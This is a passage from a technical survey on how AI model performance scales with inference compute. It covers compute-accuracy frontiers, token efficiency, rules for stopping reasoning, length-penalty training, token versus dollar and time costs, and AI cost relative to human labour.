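A flat curve below the threshold is better evidence that a model is safe. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that a curve may flatten because of the test's rules or the software around the model. The low end of the curve also matters because it shows what people with little money could do.

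Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) list three ways a system can improve without a better underlying model: more compute, better surrounding software, and access to restricted assets. A compute curve covers only the first, so evaluators would need to repeat it with better software to see how far the curve moves. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture by Brown, likewise mentions long-running software and many parallel attempts as ways to make an apparently limited model much more capable.

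Thresholds based on training compute have a related weakness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on some science and mathematics tests, a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. A rule that counts only training compute would treat these two models very differently even though they perform equally well on those tests.

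### Frontiers across models

Token count is a poor measure of computation when models differ in size. A common approximation is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 1,500 tokens performs about 96 trillion operations, and an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 performs 160 trillion. The larger model uses 85% fewer tokens but only 40% fewer operations.

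In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) refined this estimate and applied it to 19 open models on five mathematics and science tests. They added the operations used by attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The number of these operations grows with the square of the text's length. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, they counted only the active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models dominated the frontier, especially on the harder tests, because they could reason at length with relatively few operations. Some small models also reached the frontier by reasoning for longer than larger ones.

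Prucs and colleagues conclude that accuracy stops improving beyond a certain amount of compute, and that this amount was lower on easy tests than on hard ones. Their evidence comes mostly from comparing different models, each at its normal reasoning length. A frontier across models can flatten because the models that use the most compute are inefficient, even if each model would improve with more compute. Only models with adjustable effort, such as GPT-OSS with its low, medium and high settings, show directly how more reasoning affects a single model's accuracy.

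Accuracy is also a weak guide to efficiency. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles about people whose circumstances keep changing. They ranked the models by accuracy and by

token efficiency = 1,000 × accuracy / mean tokens generated,

which is the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.63.

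| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean tokens | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 6,897 | 0.133 |
| o3 | 89 | 5,869 | 0.152 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 6,232 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 14,416 | 0.052 |

GPT-5 and o3 would both be on a frontier, since GPT-5 is more accurate and o3 uses fewer tokens. The efficiency ratio ranks o3 first, but it would rank a model with 30% accuracy that used 1,000 tokens even higher, so it doesn't help someone who needs reliable answers.

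Kaiser and colleagues also separate the reasons for low efficiency. Accuracy is the share of answers a model finishes within the token limit multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct. Many inefficient models finished but gave wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished but often reached the limit, because the question and output together had to fit within 32,768 tokens. A larger limit could raise both its accuracy and its token count. Relative to the work each puzzle required, the most verbose model generated about nine times as many tokens as the least verbose.

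### Deciding when to stop reasoning

More reasoning can make an answer worse. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) had six open models reason about 963 mathematics, science and programming questions, 16 times each. They cut each piece of reasoning about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the cut with the highest measured accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9.0 percentage points lower than at that cut.

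Selection bias probably makes both figures too high, since the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. With four answers per cut, the measured loss would have been 11.1 points. It falls to 9.9 with eight and 9.0 with 16, and would probably fall further with more.

The team used these measurements to build OTBench, a benchmark for rules that decide when a model should stop reasoning. For each kind of rule, a hypothetical oracle uses the measured accuracy of every option to choose the combination with the highest average accuracy within a limit on average tokens. Repeating this at every limit gives the oracle frontier. Full reasoning scores 72.3%.

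| Kind of rule | What it decides | Budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Before starting, whether to reason fully or not at all | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Fixed budget | Before starting, a token cap for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit | During each attempt, when to stop | 14.2% | about 81% |

The experiment could only show how large the gaps between the three frontiers are, because their order was certain in advance. Routing is the same as choosing a cap of zero or a very high one, and an early-exit rule can stop every attempt wherever a cap would.

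Luck probably inflates the early-exit frontier most. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly from each of 30 cuts, so stopping early makes no difference. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will score 75% on average, and the oracle will select that cut and use its score as the model's accuracy. A fixed budget applies to all 16 attempts at a question, so its score averages over more answers and luck inflates it less. Scoring the chosen cuts on fresh answers would show how much of the gap remains.

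Guan and colleagues also tested one existing method of each kind on questions not used to train or tune it. All three fell below the oracle frontier for their kind of rule. Better rules could close part of the gap, but part of it comes from luck or information that no real rule could have. The token counts omit any computation a method uses to decide when to stop.

Training can shorten the reasoning itself. For mathematical reasoning, *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that QGLAS was designed to prevent, in which a length penalty leads training to discourage good answers.

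DRPO compares correct answers only with each other. It gives each one a weight proportional to

exp((1 − length / maximum length) / λ),

which is always positive. If the correct answers have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, the maximum is 8,000 and λ is 0.25, their weights relative to the average are 1.40, 1.09 and 0.51. With λ at 1 they are 1.10, 1.04 and 0.86, so changing λ changes how strongly training favours short reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DRPO made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers 77% shorter for a 1.1% loss in performance. The next-best method lost 4.3% for a 68% reduction, so DRPO dominates it there.

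### Tokens, money and time

Three models with the same accuracy can rank differently on each measure of cost, as in this invented example:

| Model | Tokens per answer | Price per million tokens | Tokens per second | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4,000 | $10 | 100 | 4.0 cents | 40 seconds |
| Q | 10,000 | $2 | 50 | 2.0 cents | 200 seconds |
| R | 8,000 | $6 | 400 | 4.8 cents | 20 seconds |

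P uses the fewest tokens, Q costs least and R is fastest. If P's price fell to $4, P would become the cheapest without any change to the model. A report that plots costs in dollars should therefore state the date and prices and make the token counts available so that readers can update the costs.

A report also needs to define which tokens it counts. Kaiser and colleagues counted only the tokens that a model generated, while the AISI budgets also include the tokens it read. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of notes at each of 100 steps uses 10 million tokens on reading alone. Providers often charge different prices for tokens read and tokens generated, so the same total can cost quite different amounts.

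A model given more time may not use it, so a flat curve of quality against time may mean only that the model stopped working. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) ran one model on 50 circuit-design tasks at five effort settings for up to six hours. After the second hour, the highest setting gained 10 percentage points and the next highest gained 6, but the other three gained nothing. In the failed runs at the lowest setting, the model made its last change to the circuit within the first hour.

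The time limit also affected comparisons. At the highest setting, five versions of the software around the model ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours, but only from 80% to 86% after six. A developer who tested for only two hours could have rejected software that would nearly catch up by six hours.

### What a token budget means

A model's average token use can be far below its token cap. If a model finishes 90% of its tasks with 50,000 tokens each and reaches a 1-million-token cap on the rest, it uses 145,000 tokens on average, about a seventh of the cap. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs exhausted the budget, compared with 5.8% on FrontierMath and none on HealthBench. The other runs ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer. The cap is the right horizontal axis for showing what a model could do if allowed that many tokens,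 while average use is the right one for estimating a bill.

Comparing one model's cap with another's average can be misleading. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, report that their method can outperform Gemini 3.1 Pro "under matched reasoning-length budgets". On the AIME mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with one version of their method scored 30.0% with an average of 1,945 tokens, while Gemini scored 10.0% with 2,020. But the Qwen model could use up to 8,192 tokens on a single problem. Gemini seems to have had a limit of about 2,048, since another leading model, from Kimi, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and solved no problems. The comparison probably shows how badly a model does when its reasoning is cut short, and is little evidence of how well it could reason briefly.

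A model told its budget in advance can plan for it, whereas a model stopped without warning may be halfway through a calculation. Guan and colleagues' data allow a comparison at a budget of zero. Cutting off all reasoning gave an average accuracy of 36.3%, and a prompt that asked for an immediate answer gave 37.4%, but for the largest DeepSeek model on AIME the scores were 24.2% and 30.4%. The difference could be larger at intermediate budgets, because a model told it has 2,000 tokens might use a quicker method from the start. A curve from truncated runs takes little compute to build, but reports should label it as such, and a few runs with announced budgets would show how much the scores differ.

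### When harder tasks use more compute

Hard tasks usually take more compute than easy ones, which can make returns to compute look better or worse than they are. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they evaluated spent more compute on wrong answers than on correct ones. Difficult questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so this doesn't mean that the extra reasoning caused the errors. To measure the effect of reasoning, an evaluator has to give the same model the same questions at different compute budgets.

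The opposite mistake can arise when newer models complete longer tasks and also use more tokens. Greenblatt (2026) discusses it in a Redwood Research post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Spending may rise because AI now does bigger jobs, or because it needs more compute for the same job. Only the second reason brings the cost of AI closer to that of human labour.

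Greenblatt therefore suggests dividing the AI's cost by what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose people charge $100 an hour and a model completes one-hour tasks for $10. If a newer model completes ten-hour tasks for $100, it still costs 10% as much as a person, so its price doesn't prevent further progress. If the old model instead needs eight times the compute to handle tasks twice as long, it costs $80 for $200 of human work, or 40%. Doubling the task length again at the same rate would cost $640, more than the $400 a person would charge. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but illustrates the argument with invented data.

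For each of 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR and 78 of its own security tasks, AISI recorded the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded. This minimum grew roughly in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that took people twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget is therefore too small for the longest tasks first, and a model can fail them even when it has the ability to complete them.

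Greenblatt's ratio also helps in interpreting AISI's time horizons. For the leading models, a budget 20 times as large lengthened the estimated horizon about sevenfold, so the compute budget per hour of human work replaced rose almost threefold. These budgets are caps, so actual compute use per hour may have risen less.
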